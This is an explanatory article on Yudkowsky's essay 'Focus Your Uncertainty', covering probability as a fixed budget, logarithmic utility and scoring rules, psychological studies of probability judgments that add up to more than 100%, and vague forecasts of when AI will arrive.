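# "Focus Your Uncertainty": Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on probability as a limited budget

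## The pundit's problem and how to divide 100 minutes

*Focus Your Uncertainty* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He posted it on 5 August 2007 on the group blog Overcoming Bias, as part of a long series on how to reason well. The series later moved to LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009, where the essay is now part of a sequence called "Noticing Confusion". The essay contains no equations and is about how a person can use probabilities when they feel unsure and nobody has supplied any numbers.

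A probability here is a number for how strongly someone expects an outcome. Yudkowsky's everyday word for this is anticipation. When exactly one of several outcomes will happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%, a total called probability mass. Someone who gives rain tomorrow 70% has 30% left for a dry day, and raising rain to 80% takes ten points away from the dry day. The numbers can describe one person's expectations about one day, and don't have to come from dice or long records.

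In the essay's story, bond yields may go up, go down or stay the same tomorrow. An experienced television pundit has no reason to worry about which, because the pundit can explain on air why any outcome fits a pet theory of the market, and will get full credit for it. A novice who can't improvise has to write the remarks the evening before, and must divide 100 minutes among excuses for the three outcomes.

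Probabilities seem out of the question at first, because the novice remembers them from school as "little numbers" printed next to word problems. An imagined review committee makes things worse. It would want to know why excuse number three got exactly 42 minutes, and why not 41 or 43, and the only division that the novice could defend with paperwork is equal shares. But equal shares are the right division only for someone who expects the three outcomes equally, and the novice doesn't. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a major announcement tomorrow, so bonds will probably move. Thirty-three minutes on "same" would mostly go to waste. (Yudkowsky slides from bond yields to bond prices around here. The two move in opposite directions, but no harm comes of it, since the argument needs only three outcomes that exclude one another.)

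In deciding how to divide the minutes, the novice keeps returning to how well each outcome would fit the theory, which doesn't help because all three fit. Yudkowsky describes "an uncrossable gap" between the minutes, which are conserved, and the ability to explain things, which is unlimited. Anticipation is conserved too, so thinking of a reason why prices might rise makes the novice expect to need the other two excuses less. Extra anticipation would not help either, since it would not come with extra minutes. The essay closes by wishing for an art of "squeezing as much anticipation as possible into whichever outcome will actually happen", and asks what to call it and what its rules would be, without naming any.

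### Why the minutes follow the probabilities

The essay does contain one piece of mathematics, in a parenthesis. The novice works out that an excuse's utility, meaning its value if it turns out to be the one needed, is "logarithmic in time spent preparing the excuse". Under a logarithm, every doubling of the time adds the same amount, so going from 5 minutes to 10 improves an excuse as much as going from 30 to 60.

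Call the three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the three preparation times t₁, t₂ and t₃. The novice wants the largest possible value of

p₁ log t₁ + p₂ log t₂ + p₃ log t₃, where t₁ + t₂ + t₃ = 100.

The slope of log t is 1/t, so a little more time on an outcome adds to the sum at the rate p/t. If that rate were higher for "up" than for "down", the novice could gain by moving time from "down" to "up" until the two rates were equal. So p/t is the same for all three outcomes at the best division, which means the times are proportional to the probabilities. Since the times add up to 100 minutes and the probabilities add up to 1, each outcome gets 100p minutes.

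If a novice gives "up" 60%, "down" 35% and "same" 5%, the best division is 60, 35 and 5 minutes, which makes p/t equal to 0.01 in every case. A novice who used the committee's equal thirds would need about 132 minutes to do as well, on average, as the proportional novice does with 100.

The proportional split depends on the logarithm. If each minute improved an excuse by the same amount, a minute on "up" would be worth 0.60, a minute on "down" 0.35 and a minute on "same" 0.05, so all 100 should go to "up". Yudkowsky describes a similar case in an earlier and longer essay, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. A player spreads a dollar of play money over three coloured lights and receives in real money whatever share was on the winning colour. If red wins six times in ten and the other two colours twice each, a 60–20–20 split earns 44 cents a round on average, while putting the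 whole dollar on red earns 60. Yudkowsky also cites a 1966 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards asked people to guess the colour of cards, 70% of them blue. People guessed blue about 70% of the time, and about 76% of the time when each correct guess paid a nickel. Matching the proportions was a mistake, because those guesses would be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for guessing blue every time.

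Other curves give other divisions. If an excuse's worth grows with the square root of time, the times become proportional to p². If an excuse with hardly any preparation is a disaster, as with a curve such as −1/t, they become proportional to the square root of p, and the long shots get more time. One LessWrong reader thought any pundit should care only about never having a weak excuse, which would lead to the committee's equal thirds.

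| Worth of t minutes spent on the excuse that the pundit needs | Up (60%) | Down (35%) | Same (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| √t | 74 | 25 | 0.5 |
| log t | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| −1/t | 49 | 37 | 14 |
| Only the weakest excuse counts | 33 | 33 | 33 |

### Where the logarithm comes from

One reader complained in the comments that the logarithm "dropped out of the sky". It's a fair complaint, and another reader answered it by running the argument backwards. Assume that the pundit already gives an outcome of probability p the share p of the time, and ask which utility function U would make that the best thing to do. With two outcomes the condition is

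p · U′(p) = (1 − p) · U′(1 − p), for every p,

where U′ is the slope of U. The logarithm satisfies it, because its slope is 1/p and both sides come to 1. So do plenty of other functions. The reader pointed out that U′(x) can be g(x)/x for any function g that takes the same value at x and at 1 − x. Choosing g(x) = x(1 − x), for instance, gives U(x) = x − x²/2, which has no logarithm in it anywhere.

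That freedom disappears with a third outcome. Let h(x) be x · U′(x). Proportional shares are best for every set of probabilities only if h always has the same value at all three shares. For any two shares a and b, there is a share c small enough that a + c and b + c are both below 1. Some set of probabilities contains both a and c, so h(a) = h(c). Another contains b and c, so h(b) = h(c). Therefore h(a) = h(b) for any a and b, which makes h a constant, k. The slope of U is then k/x, so U must be a logarithm, apart from its scale and an added constant. At 60–35–5, the quadratic alternative gives h the unequal values 0.24, 0.2275 and 0.0475, so the novice would do better to move some minutes out of "same".

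So the parenthesis is an assumption, but with three outcomes it is the only one under which the minutes exactly match the anticipation, provided the same smooth curve applies to every excuse. The logarithm is also used to score forecasts after the event.

Several readers doubted that the same curve applies to every excuse, because an audience wants little explanation for an expected result and a good one for a surprise. One reader imagined a physics teacher held at gunpoint, with 100 minutes to prepare an explanation for each possible result of the hammer-and-feather drop on the Moon. The teacher is nearly certain that the two land together, and explaining that result needs perhaps one minute of preparation. A calculus instructor's blog post, *Recitation instructors, TV pundits, and Poincare* (2007), makes a similar point about teaching, that some questions students seldom ask take a long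 time to prepare for.

This objection conflates how long an excuse takes to write with how much it is worth. If the excuse for "same" merely takes three times as many minutes to reach the same standard, its worth is log(t/3). That is log t minus a constant, which doesn't depend on how the time is divided, so the best split is still 60–35–5. If a good excuse for "same" is worth more, the split does change. When each outcome has a weight w for what is at stake, the best times are proportional to w times p. With a weight of four on "same" and one on the others, the novice should spend about 52, 30 and 17 minutes. The same method still gives the best split, but anyone who wants to work out the novice's anticipation from the timetable now has to know the weights as well.

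Another reader recognised the 100p solution as the Kelly strategy. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how a gambler should size bets so that money grows as fast as possible in the long run. A gambler who has to spread a whole bankroll over the horses in a race, and who wants the highest expected logarithm of wealth, bets a share on each horse equal to its chance of winning. The bookmaker's odds drop out of the calculation, as the slow excuse did, because they only add a constant. But gamblers have a reason to use the logarithm that the pundit lacks. They stake the winnings from one race on the next, so their wealth multiplies from race to race, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum. The pundit gets a new 100 minutes every evening and can't carry over gains from the evening before.

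### The Dexter-Sinister joke

Late in the essay, the novice worries that without guidance people might use any numbers at all, perhaps pairs of right and left numbers called "DS for Dexter-Sinister", from the Latin for right and left. DS actually stands for Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s and which describes uncertainty with two numbers for each outcome.

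The theory lets a person place belief on a group of outcomes without dividing it among the members. *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes* (Van Wallendael and Hastie, 1990) illustrates this with somebody who has four competing hypotheses. They can start with all their belief on "one of these four" and none on any single one, then move it to smaller groups as evidence arrives. For the bond market, a person might commit 40% to "up" and 20% to "down" and leave 40% on "one of the three". The lower number for "up" is then 40%, the belief committed to it outright, and the upper number is 80%, which adds the 40% that could still go to it. "Down" runs from 20% to 60%, and "same" from 0 to 40%. The total is still 100%, but Shafer doesn't require all of it to go to single outcomes.

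Yudkowsky replies, in another parenthesis, that the novice still has only 100 minutes. However many numbers the novice considers, they must finally divide the time in one way, and under the logarithm some single set of probabilities would have produced the same division.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities would agree that the minutes must be divided but deny that this settles anything about belief. They hold that a person with thin evidence should have a range of probabilities, or a whole set of distributions, instead of a single one. Bruno de Finetti proposed in the 1930s that single subjective probabilities could measure strength of belief, but many thought this "unwarrantably restrictive", as Narens (2003) recounts, partly because it excluded theories of evidence like Shafer's. For defenders of imprecise probabilities, a novice whose range for "up" runs from 40% to 80% must still pick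 a timetable, and 60–35–5 is one defensible pick among many. The next evening, the novice could pick 50–40–10 on the same evidence without having changed any opinion, so the chosen timetable may or may not reflect a single belief.

Experiments give this some support. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable prefer betting on their own judgment to betting on an equally probable chance event, and even pay a premium to do so. A pundit who is proud of knowing about rate rises might likewise over-prepare for them. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* reports a study of hypothetical legal cases in which people distinguished the weight of the evidence from the likelihood of guilt. When evidence pointed to different suspects, most people continued to support the suspects it implicated, but a minority withdrew support and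 expressed indecision. Some people do seem to keep something like a second number in mind. This weakens the idea that everyone holds one exact probability, but the pundit still has to divide the time.

### Do people's expectations add up?

Yudkowsky says "the fascinating part" is that when one outcome comes to seem more likely, the others come to seem less likely. This is a claim about psychology, and psychologists had tested it long before 2007. It often fails when there are three or more outcomes.

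In 1985 Lori Robinson and Reid Hastie gave people murder mysteries with several suspects and asked for each suspect's probability of guilt as the clues came in. People tended to adjust only the probability for the suspect a clue concerned. Even when a clue cleared someone completely, they often left the other suspects' probabilities unchanged. In one of the experiments, the number of incriminating clues varied from person to person. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, estimated from a graph in the 1985 paper that the suspects' probabilities added up to about 150% with no such clues, 250% with two and 430% with four.

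The follow-up by Van Wallendael and Hastie makes it unlikely that these people had lost track of their earlier answers. They told 40 students that exactly one suspect was guilty, kept all the suspects' ratings on the screen together, and let the students change any of them before going on. The students adjusted their ratings after 189 clues. In 35% of those cases they changed only the rating of the suspect the clue was about, and in 52% they raised some ratings and lowered others, though rarely by the amounts that probability theory requires. Students fairly often named a murderer at 90% while rating a second suspect at 80% or 85%.

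Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). People judge descriptions of events, they proposed, by weighing the support for the description in front of them against the support for its alternative:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

When the alternative groups several possibilities together, as "some other suspect" does, people don't add up the evidence for each one. They therefore give the alternative too little support and the suspect in question too high a probability. When they judge every suspect this way, the probabilities total more than 100%. With only two outcomes, the alternative is a single possibility, and the theory predicts that the two probabilities add up to 100%.

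Koehler and colleagues tested this on 115 Stanford students and staff. In each of 16 questions, participants read that a student was definitely majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, learned of one course the student had taken, and gave the probability of one major. The experimenters scattered the questions and changed the students' first names, so that nothing prompted people to make the four answers for a course add up to 100%. They did explain in the instructions that 35% for one major meant 65% for the others. Average totals were 142% for modern physics, 161% for French literature, 196% for Western civilization and 218% for statistics. Only 7 of the 115 people had a total of 100% or less.

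The order of those four courses matters more for the essay than the size of the totals. Statistics goes well with all the social sciences, and physics with none of them. Evidence that fitted all four majors raised people's estimates for all four together, which is impossible for real probabilities. Likewise, the total for four suspects in a murder story rose from 143% to 181% when the experimenters added details that mostly made the suspects look guiltier. Like the pundit, people in these experiments let how well an outcome fits the story, which has no upper limit, influence their probabilities, which should total 100%.

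Totals fell when the researchers asked what proportion of the students in a course had each major, from 157% to 111% in the case of French literature. Zhao and Osherson (2014), in *Category-based updating*, found that when people learn that one outcome is impossible, the probabilities of salient categories hold roughly steady, so people do keep some sense of a fixed amount, though at the level of the category. Van Wallendael and Hastie suggest that many people may treat probability as something to share out only when there are two hypotheses, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report totals both above and below 100% even then. Expertise doesn't prevent totals above 100%, which Koehler and colleagues also cite in the judgments of physicians and options traders.

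Yudkowsky's novice, who feels "down" and "same" become less likely as "up" becomes more likely, is therefore more consistent than most people in these studies. The Federal Reserve's announcement helps by nearly ruling out "same", which leaves something close to a two-outcome problem. The 100-minute limit helps more, because the novice can't spend 60 minutes on each of three excuses, whereas participants in the experiments could assign 60% to each of three suspects.

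## Why a theory that fits every outcome explains nothing

In *Focus Your Uncertainty*, a market theory that fits all three outcomes doesn't help the novice pundit divide the preparation time among them, but the experienced pundit who holds one still gets full marks whichever outcome occurs. Yudkowsky doesn't say in the essay that such a theory explains nothing. He argued for that stronger claim in other essays he posted around the same time, and had already quantified it in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*.

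### The essays on either side

*Focus Your Uncertainty* appeared about a week into *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, a sequence that Yudkowsky posted between 28 July and 11 September 2007 about answers that sound informative but aren't. The first essay in the sequence, *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, argues that people should be able to use a belief to predict what they will experience or, better, what they won't. Someone who knows the strength of gravity and believes that a building is 120 metres tall can expect to hear a bowling ball land about five seconds after it leaves the roof. A student who has learned that a novelist is "retropositional" can repeat the word in a quiz, but has no idea what to expect from the novels. *Focus Your Uncertainty* adds that people have only a fixed amount of anticipation to divide among possible outcomes.

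"If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge," Yudkowsky wrote in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, using himself as the example. A man in a chatroom reported that a friend had chest pains, and that paramedics had come, told the friend it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky was puzzled, because he thought paramedics had to take such patients to hospital, but he decided they must have known best, when in fact the friend had made the story up.

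In *Fake Explanations*, physics students touch a metal plate next to a hot radiator and find the near side cool and the far side warm. They offer various explanations, but none of the students says that it seems impossible. The instructor had turned the plate round before they came in. Yudkowsky calls "because of heat conduction", used this way, a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread over its outcomes, and it is highest when every outcome is equally likely. The equation for heat flow does make sharp predictions about the temperatures across a plate, but the students were using its vocabulary without the equation.

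*Conservation of Expected Evidence* applies the fixed budget to a belief before and after a piece of evidence. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described in 1631 how judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life too, because witches pretend. Both can't count towards guilt. The present probability of a hypothesis H has to equal the average of the probabilities it would have after each possible result:

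P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E).

If someone is 70% sure of a hypothesis and sees an 80% chance of finding evidence that would raise their confidence to 75%, then not finding it must lower their confidence to 50%.

The 2015 ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* put these essays in a different order. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* opens a part called "Fake Beliefs", and *Focus Your Uncertainty* opens the next part, "Noticing Confusion". *Your Strength as a Rationalist* is seventh of the ten essays in that part, and *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is ninth. *Fake Explanations* is in a separate part. The pundit's story therefore serves as an introduction to evidence in the book, whereas on the blog it followed several essays on people who profess beliefs they don't act on.

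### How to score a forecast

In *A Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay spread over the colours a light might flash. To show why anyone should spread it carefully, he replaces the clay with the dollar of play money and asks how an experimenter should pay the players.

If the experimenter pays whatever a player bet on the winning colour, the player does best to put the whole dollar on the colour that seems most likely, as in the earlier game. The experimenter then learns which colour that is, but not how likely the player thinks it is. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, includes the yes-or-no version as an exercise, in which forecasters lose points in proportion to the gap between their probability and the result. Anyone who thinks the chance is above one half then does best to say 100%.

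A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual probabilities. Yudkowsky's first candidate pays a dollar minus the squared error on the winning colour, so a bet of 0.3 has an error of 0.7 and earns 51 cents. As he states it, this rule is proper for two colours but not for three. If a light flashes red 50% of the time, blue 30% and green 20%, the best bets are about 61.3, 35.5 and 3.2 cents. Apart from a factor of two, his rule is the same quadratic curve that failed for the pundit's third excuse. The usual version, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, solves the problem by adding up the squared errors on all the colours, including the losing ones.

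Yudkowsky rejects squared errors for a different reason. He wants the total to come out the same whether two flashes count as two predictions or as one. A player gives green 60% on the first flash, and gives blue 25% on the second if green comes first. Together that is a 15% prediction of green and then blue, so the rule must satisfy

Score(0.15) = Score(0.60) + Score(0.25),

and likewise for every other pair of probabilities. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition in this way, and no other reasonable function does, apart from multiples of it. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and the three scores are −2.74, −0.74 and −2. Closer to zero is better, and halving the probability costs one bit. (His numbers happen to be a poor test, because 0.4² + 0.75² = 0.85², so the squared errors add up as well. If green had been at 50%, they wouldn't.)

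The logarithmic score is also proper. A novice who believes in 60–35–5 expects −1.19 bits from reporting those numbers and −1.58 from reporting equal thirds. The difference of 0.4 bits corresponds to a factor of 1.32, which is why the committee's timetable required 132 minutes for 100 minutes' work. The entropy of the novice's distribution is 1.19 bits, the expected score without its minus sign.

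McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* argues that a score should depend only on the probability given to what happened. Its example uses a coin and a die, both of unknown bias. Someone tosses the coin, and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. Amy gives heads 70%, tails and a six 10%, and tails and any other number 20%. Beatrice gives the same outcomes 70%, 15% and 15%. The coin lands heads, so the die is not rolled. Brier's rule still penalises Amy by 0.14 and Beatrice by 0.135, purely because they disagreed about the die, whereas the logarithmic rule gives them the same score. If the score depends only on the probability of the actual outcome, the argument from the pundit's third excuse leaves only the logarithmic rule. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this for smooth rules in 1966, and McCutcheon shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary.

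Critics usually complain that the logarithmic score is too harsh. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and the economist Reinhard Selten objected to making that "an unforgivable sin". He added that people seldom have good grounds for choosing between one in 100,000 and one in ten billion, a choice that can change the score by 17 bits. McCutcheon replies that anyone who really meant 0% would take unlimited bets against the event, and that even a one-in-a-trillion surprise lowers the score by only about 40 bits. This is a good answer about zeros, but a perfect record on 40 yes-or-no questions gains only 40 bits over guessing, so a careless tiny probability can still ruin a long and otherwise excellent record.

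### A number from 0 to 99

Yudkowsky's main example is an experiment whose result is a whole number from 0 to 99, such as the cents in the price of a bag of walnuts. A precise theory gives 51 a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 99 numbers, at about 0.1% each. A vague theory gives 90% to the fifties, or 9% to each number from 50 to 59. Someone who knows nothing about the result would give every number 1%.

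The price ends in 51. The precise theory gave that number ten times as much probability as the vague theory did, so the evidence favours it by 10 to 1, even though supporters of both can say they were 90% sure of a prediction that came true. Someone who started with even odds between the two should now be 91% sure of the precise theory. For the vague theory to gain as much from any number in the fifties, it would have to give each of the ten numbers 90%, or 900% in all. The pundit who gets full marks for every outcome is likewise assigning more than 100% in total.

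Even odds may favor the precise theory too much, though. There are 100 theories of the form "always this number" and only ten of the form "somewhere in this group of ten". Someone who finds the two kinds equally plausible has to divide the same probability among ten times as many precise theories, so "the fifties" starts out ten times likelier than "51". The first 51 makes the two equally likely, and a second puts the precise theory ahead by 10 to 1. Yudkowsky also includes total ignorance, with starting odds of 1 to 10 to 200 for "51", "the fifties" and total ignorance. Two 51s in a row then raise the precise theory from 0.5% to 89%.

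A precise theory scores worse when the results vary. Suppose the results are 52, 51 and 58. The table gives each theory's score in bits, including a fourth theory that is confident and wrong.

| Theory | Probability of 51 | Score after 51 | Score after 52, 51 and 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise (90% on 51) | 90% | −0.2 | −20.1 |
| Vague (90% on the fifties) | 9% | −3.5 | −10.4 |
| Total ignorance | 1% | −6.6 | −19.9 |
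| Confident and wrong (90% on 0 to 9) | 0.1% | −9.8 | −29.4 |

The vague theory now beats the precise one by a factor of about 800. The precise theory has even fallen slightly behind total ignorance, although Yudkowsky, who rounds to powers of ten, calls those two equal. The fourth theory has done worse than total ignorance since the first result. So a person who knows only that the price is somewhere in the fifties should say that, without being more specific.

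Sometimes the best anyone can do is spread probability evenly over the outcomes. Twenty coin flips can come out in 1,048,576 ways, and the theory that the coin is fair gives each the same probability, so it scores −20 bits whatever happens. That doesn't refute it, because no rival theory did better. A theory made up afterwards, that the coin was rigged to produce exactly this sequence, would score zero, the highest possible score. But anyone who had a 1% suspicion of rigging beforehand had to spread that 1% over all the possible sequences. The flips rule out every rigged sequence except one, which leaves the suspicion of rigging at 1%.

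The theory that a coin is fair allows every sequence of flips, but it still predicts some totals much more strongly than others. It gives a probability of more than 99% to getting between 450 and 550 heads in 1,000 flips, while someone who thought every total from 0 to 1,000 equally likely would give that about 10%. So whether a theory "fits every outcome" depends on which outcomes one lists. Similarly, economists who believe that markets are efficient think bond yields could move either way tomorrow, and that pundits shouldn't be able to predict the move better than the market does. That theory fits "up" and "down" equally well, but a pundit with a long winning record would be evidence against it.

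### Calibration and discrimination

Someone who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often such events happen. "Yes" and "no" each get 50%, and one of them is right, so exactly half of the answers given 50% are right. But this person's answers lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

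Yudkowsky compares two players on a quiz of ten questions. One knows nothing and says 50% every time, which gives the full set of correct answers a probability of 1/1024, a score of −10 bits. The other is 90% sure of every answer and gets eight right. This player is overconfident but still gives the correct set a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1², about 0.004, and scores −7.9 bits. Saying 80% would have improved the score to −7.2 bits. With a third mistake, the overconfident player would have scored −11 bits, worse than the player who knew nothing.

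Poor calibration is easier to correct than a lack of knowledge. If somebody says "a million to one" and is right nine times out of ten, listeners can read it as "nine to one". But reinterpreting the odds can't make the speaker right 19 times out of 20, because that takes knowledge of the subject. A vague theory can also be perfectly calibrated. If its supporters say there is a 90% chance that a price will end up in the fifties, and they are right nine times out of ten, they will still lose to anyone who can predict the exact number.

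### Popper, and predictions made after the event

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar demand without the arithmetic, holding that a scientific theory must forbid something. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which physicists of the day had reason to think improbable, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have shown the theory to be false. By contrast, Popper thought that Freud's and Adler's theories could accommodate any human behaviour. In Yudkowsky's terms, the more outcomes a theory rules out, the more probability it can assign to the rest, and a theory that can explain any experience is equivalent to total ignorance.

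Popper and Yudkowsky disagree about what a test does. Popper thought that a failed prediction could refute a theory, but that successes could never make it probable. Yudkowsky applies the same rule to both, and they differ only in how strong the evidence is. Compared with total ignorance, a walnut price ending in 82 counts against the precise theory by about 10 to 1, while a price ending in 51 counts in its favour by 90 to 1. The theory itself predicts one failure in ten. Scoring theories this way also works better for the hypothesis that a coin is fair, which rules out no sequence of flips. Popper had to add a working rule that scientists should treat extremely improbable results as if the theory forbade them.

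All these calculations need theories that assign definite probabilities, which the students at the radiator didn't have. They looked at the result and judged how well an explanation fitted it, and someone judging this way can say that any number of results fit. Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently powerful mind could work out how well the explainer would say each possible result fits, then scale those ratings so that they add up to 100%. If the explainer would say that every result fits equally well, each result gets an equal share of the probability.

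The claim that such a theory amounts to ignorance depends on treating outcomes that are equally easy to explain as equally probable, which can misjudge the person. The novice can explain all three outcomes equally easily but still expects "same" much less than the others. The novice therefore has some knowledge from elsewhere, even though the market theory contains none. Yudkowsky makes a related point about Carl Sagan's story of a man who claims to have an invisible dragon in his garage. When visitors propose to test the air, look for footprints or throw flour, the man knows beforehand which excuse he will need. This shows that he expects exactly the same results as the sceptics, even though he says there is a dragon.

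Probability theory doesn't require anyone to work out a prediction before seeing the result. Yudkowsky says scientists need the custom of writing predictions down in advance because people otherwise adjust what their theory says. His standard example of a theory that could fit any outcome is phlogiston, the substance that 18th-century chemists thought escaped from burning things. But the theory originally implied that metals would become lighter as they lost phlogiston. When they became heavier instead, some defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

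He also warns against dismissing every theory that makes no numerical predictions and was proposed after the facts it explains. In the 19th century, natural selection mostly explained what naturalists had already seen. Physicists, whose theories were far more exact, calculated that the Sun could have burned for at most 40 million years, which seemed too short for evolution. But they didn't know about nuclear reactions, and the vaguer theory was right. Many uncertain predictions can also add up to strong evidence. If a theory makes a hundred yes-or-no predictions with 80% confidence and 80 come true, the results favor it over coin-flipping by more than 200 million to one.

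Old evidence can also be strong evidence. Newton's theory put the shift in Mercury's orbit at 5,557 seconds of arc per century, astronomers measured 5,600, and Einstein's theory accounted for the difference decades later. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians have trouble counting this as support for Einstein's theory. Once astronomers are certain of a measurement, its probability is 100% under every theory, so Bayes' theorem doesn't change the probability of any theory. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2022) respond in *The Value Provided by a Scientific Explanation* by analysing what an explanation adds to a theory beyond a mere prediction.

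A simpler reply, in keeping with Yudkowsky's approach, is to ask what probability each theory would have assigned to the measurement before anyone made it. For Einstein's theory, that probability follows from the equations, which allow only one number for Mercury. The market theory's probability has to come from the pundit, who has already seen the closing prices and can adjust the answer to fit them.

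## Vague AI forecasts and the appeal to uncertainty

A pundit who wants to be right whatever happens can also word a forecast loosely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and "could also be considerably further out". Those words would fit its arrival in 2027 or 2045 equally well. Amodei adds that the timing deserves its own essay, so he may not have meant this as a forecast.

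Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to naming a date in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post about pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he thinks "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", where "similar" refers to AI's recent results in mathematics.

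Pachocki's forecast would fit an avalanche in 2027 or in 2031, because "as soon as" sets only the earliest date. It would also fit no avalanche at all, because Pachocki called one no more than conceivable. "Avalanche" and "fundamental" are also vague enough that people could argue about whether a good year counts. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with the forecast.

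Readers who had never considered the possibility do learn something from the word "could". If they raise their probability from 0.1% to 5% and the avalanche comes, they will score 5.6 bits better. But they can't tell from the wording that they should stop at 5%.

The post is about a logarithmic score called log-perplexity, which is the average logarithmic penalty for the probabilities a model gave to each next piece of unseen text, so lower is better. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results at 0.76. A scale like that makes it easy to write a forecast that could be scored, such as a 70% chance that OpenAI reports a figure below 0.70 on the same test data by the end of 2027.

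Pachocki also says to expect "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. That is firmer than "could", but nobody can score the forecast until someone defines "transformative", and a model's place on the scale doesn't by itself determine what it can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores though they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. He also quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

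### What words cost

Most forecasters who avoid numbers use something more informative than "could". US intelligence analysts have seven official phrases for probability, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). "Likely" covers 55% to 80%. Defenders of such phrases say that finer distinctions would be arbitrary.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether forecasts lose accuracy when their probabilities are made less precise. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts of geopolitical events from a tournament and rounded them into bands that matched common phrases, including the ones that intelligence analysts are supposed to use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions were not just noise.

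Precision matters more when each phrase covers a wider band of probabilities. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster would say 78%, but the reader sees only "likely" and assumes the middle of its band, 67.5%. The expected loss is only about 0.04 bits per question. If the only phrases are "likely" and "unlikely", read as 75% and 25%, a forecaster who would have said 97% loses an expected 0.27 bits per question, or 27 bits over a hundred questions.

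Rounding reduces accuracy most for the best forecasters, who have the most accuracy to lose. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that rounding discards the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters", and Jeffrey Friedman said the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. Risks of 0.1% and 3% can both become "almost no chance", although the second is thirty times the first.

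This assumes that readers know which range of probabilities a phrase stands for. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair" chance of success. The officers who chose the word meant odds of roughly three to one against, but the White House took it more favourably. Friedman and colleagues cite an account that General Gray, who worked on the assessment, was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

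The tournament undercuts the general claim that probabilities finer than a few verbal categories are always false precision. But it can't show that anyone can tell a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work people can do, by 2040 from a 25% chance. Tournament forecasters could learn from one result after another, but AGI will arrive at most once.

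### Humbali's argument

Some people accept putting numbers on forecasts but think that uncertainty should move those numbers in a particular direction. Yudkowsky caricatured the idea in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue about attempts to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. Its main target was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra's median date for AI powerful enough to transform the world was in the early 2050s, which the dialogue rounds to 2050.

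Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier, though he wouldn't name a year. Chris Humbali, a character who presents himself as a defender of "good calibration" and "intellectual humility", says this makes Yudkowsky overconfident. He argues that anyone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each of the years before then, so their distribution has lower entropy. Since Yudkowsky might be wrong, and doubt should push a distribution towards higher entropy, Humbali concludes that Yudkowsky should move towards the later dates in Cotra's report.

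Yudkowsky replies that this argument proves too much. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away has far more entropy than either of theirs, but it implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that this would seem overconfident. He then decides that a median 30 years away must be the most uncertain forecast possible, since a later median would imply that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one would imply that it probably will.

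Someone who spreads their probability for AGI's arrival evenly over the next 100 years gives each year 1%, and the entropy is 6.6 bits. Spreading it evenly over 10,000 years gives each year 0.01% and doubles the entropy to 13.3 bits. The person with the wider spread is more uncertain about the year AGI will arrive, but is 99% sure that it won't arrive in the next 100 years.

An "even" spread also depends on how someone has divided up the outcomes:

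| Outcomes that get equal probability | Chance of AGI within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Each of the next 100 years | 100% |
| Up to 10 years, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 | 50% |
| Within 100 years, later, never | 33% |
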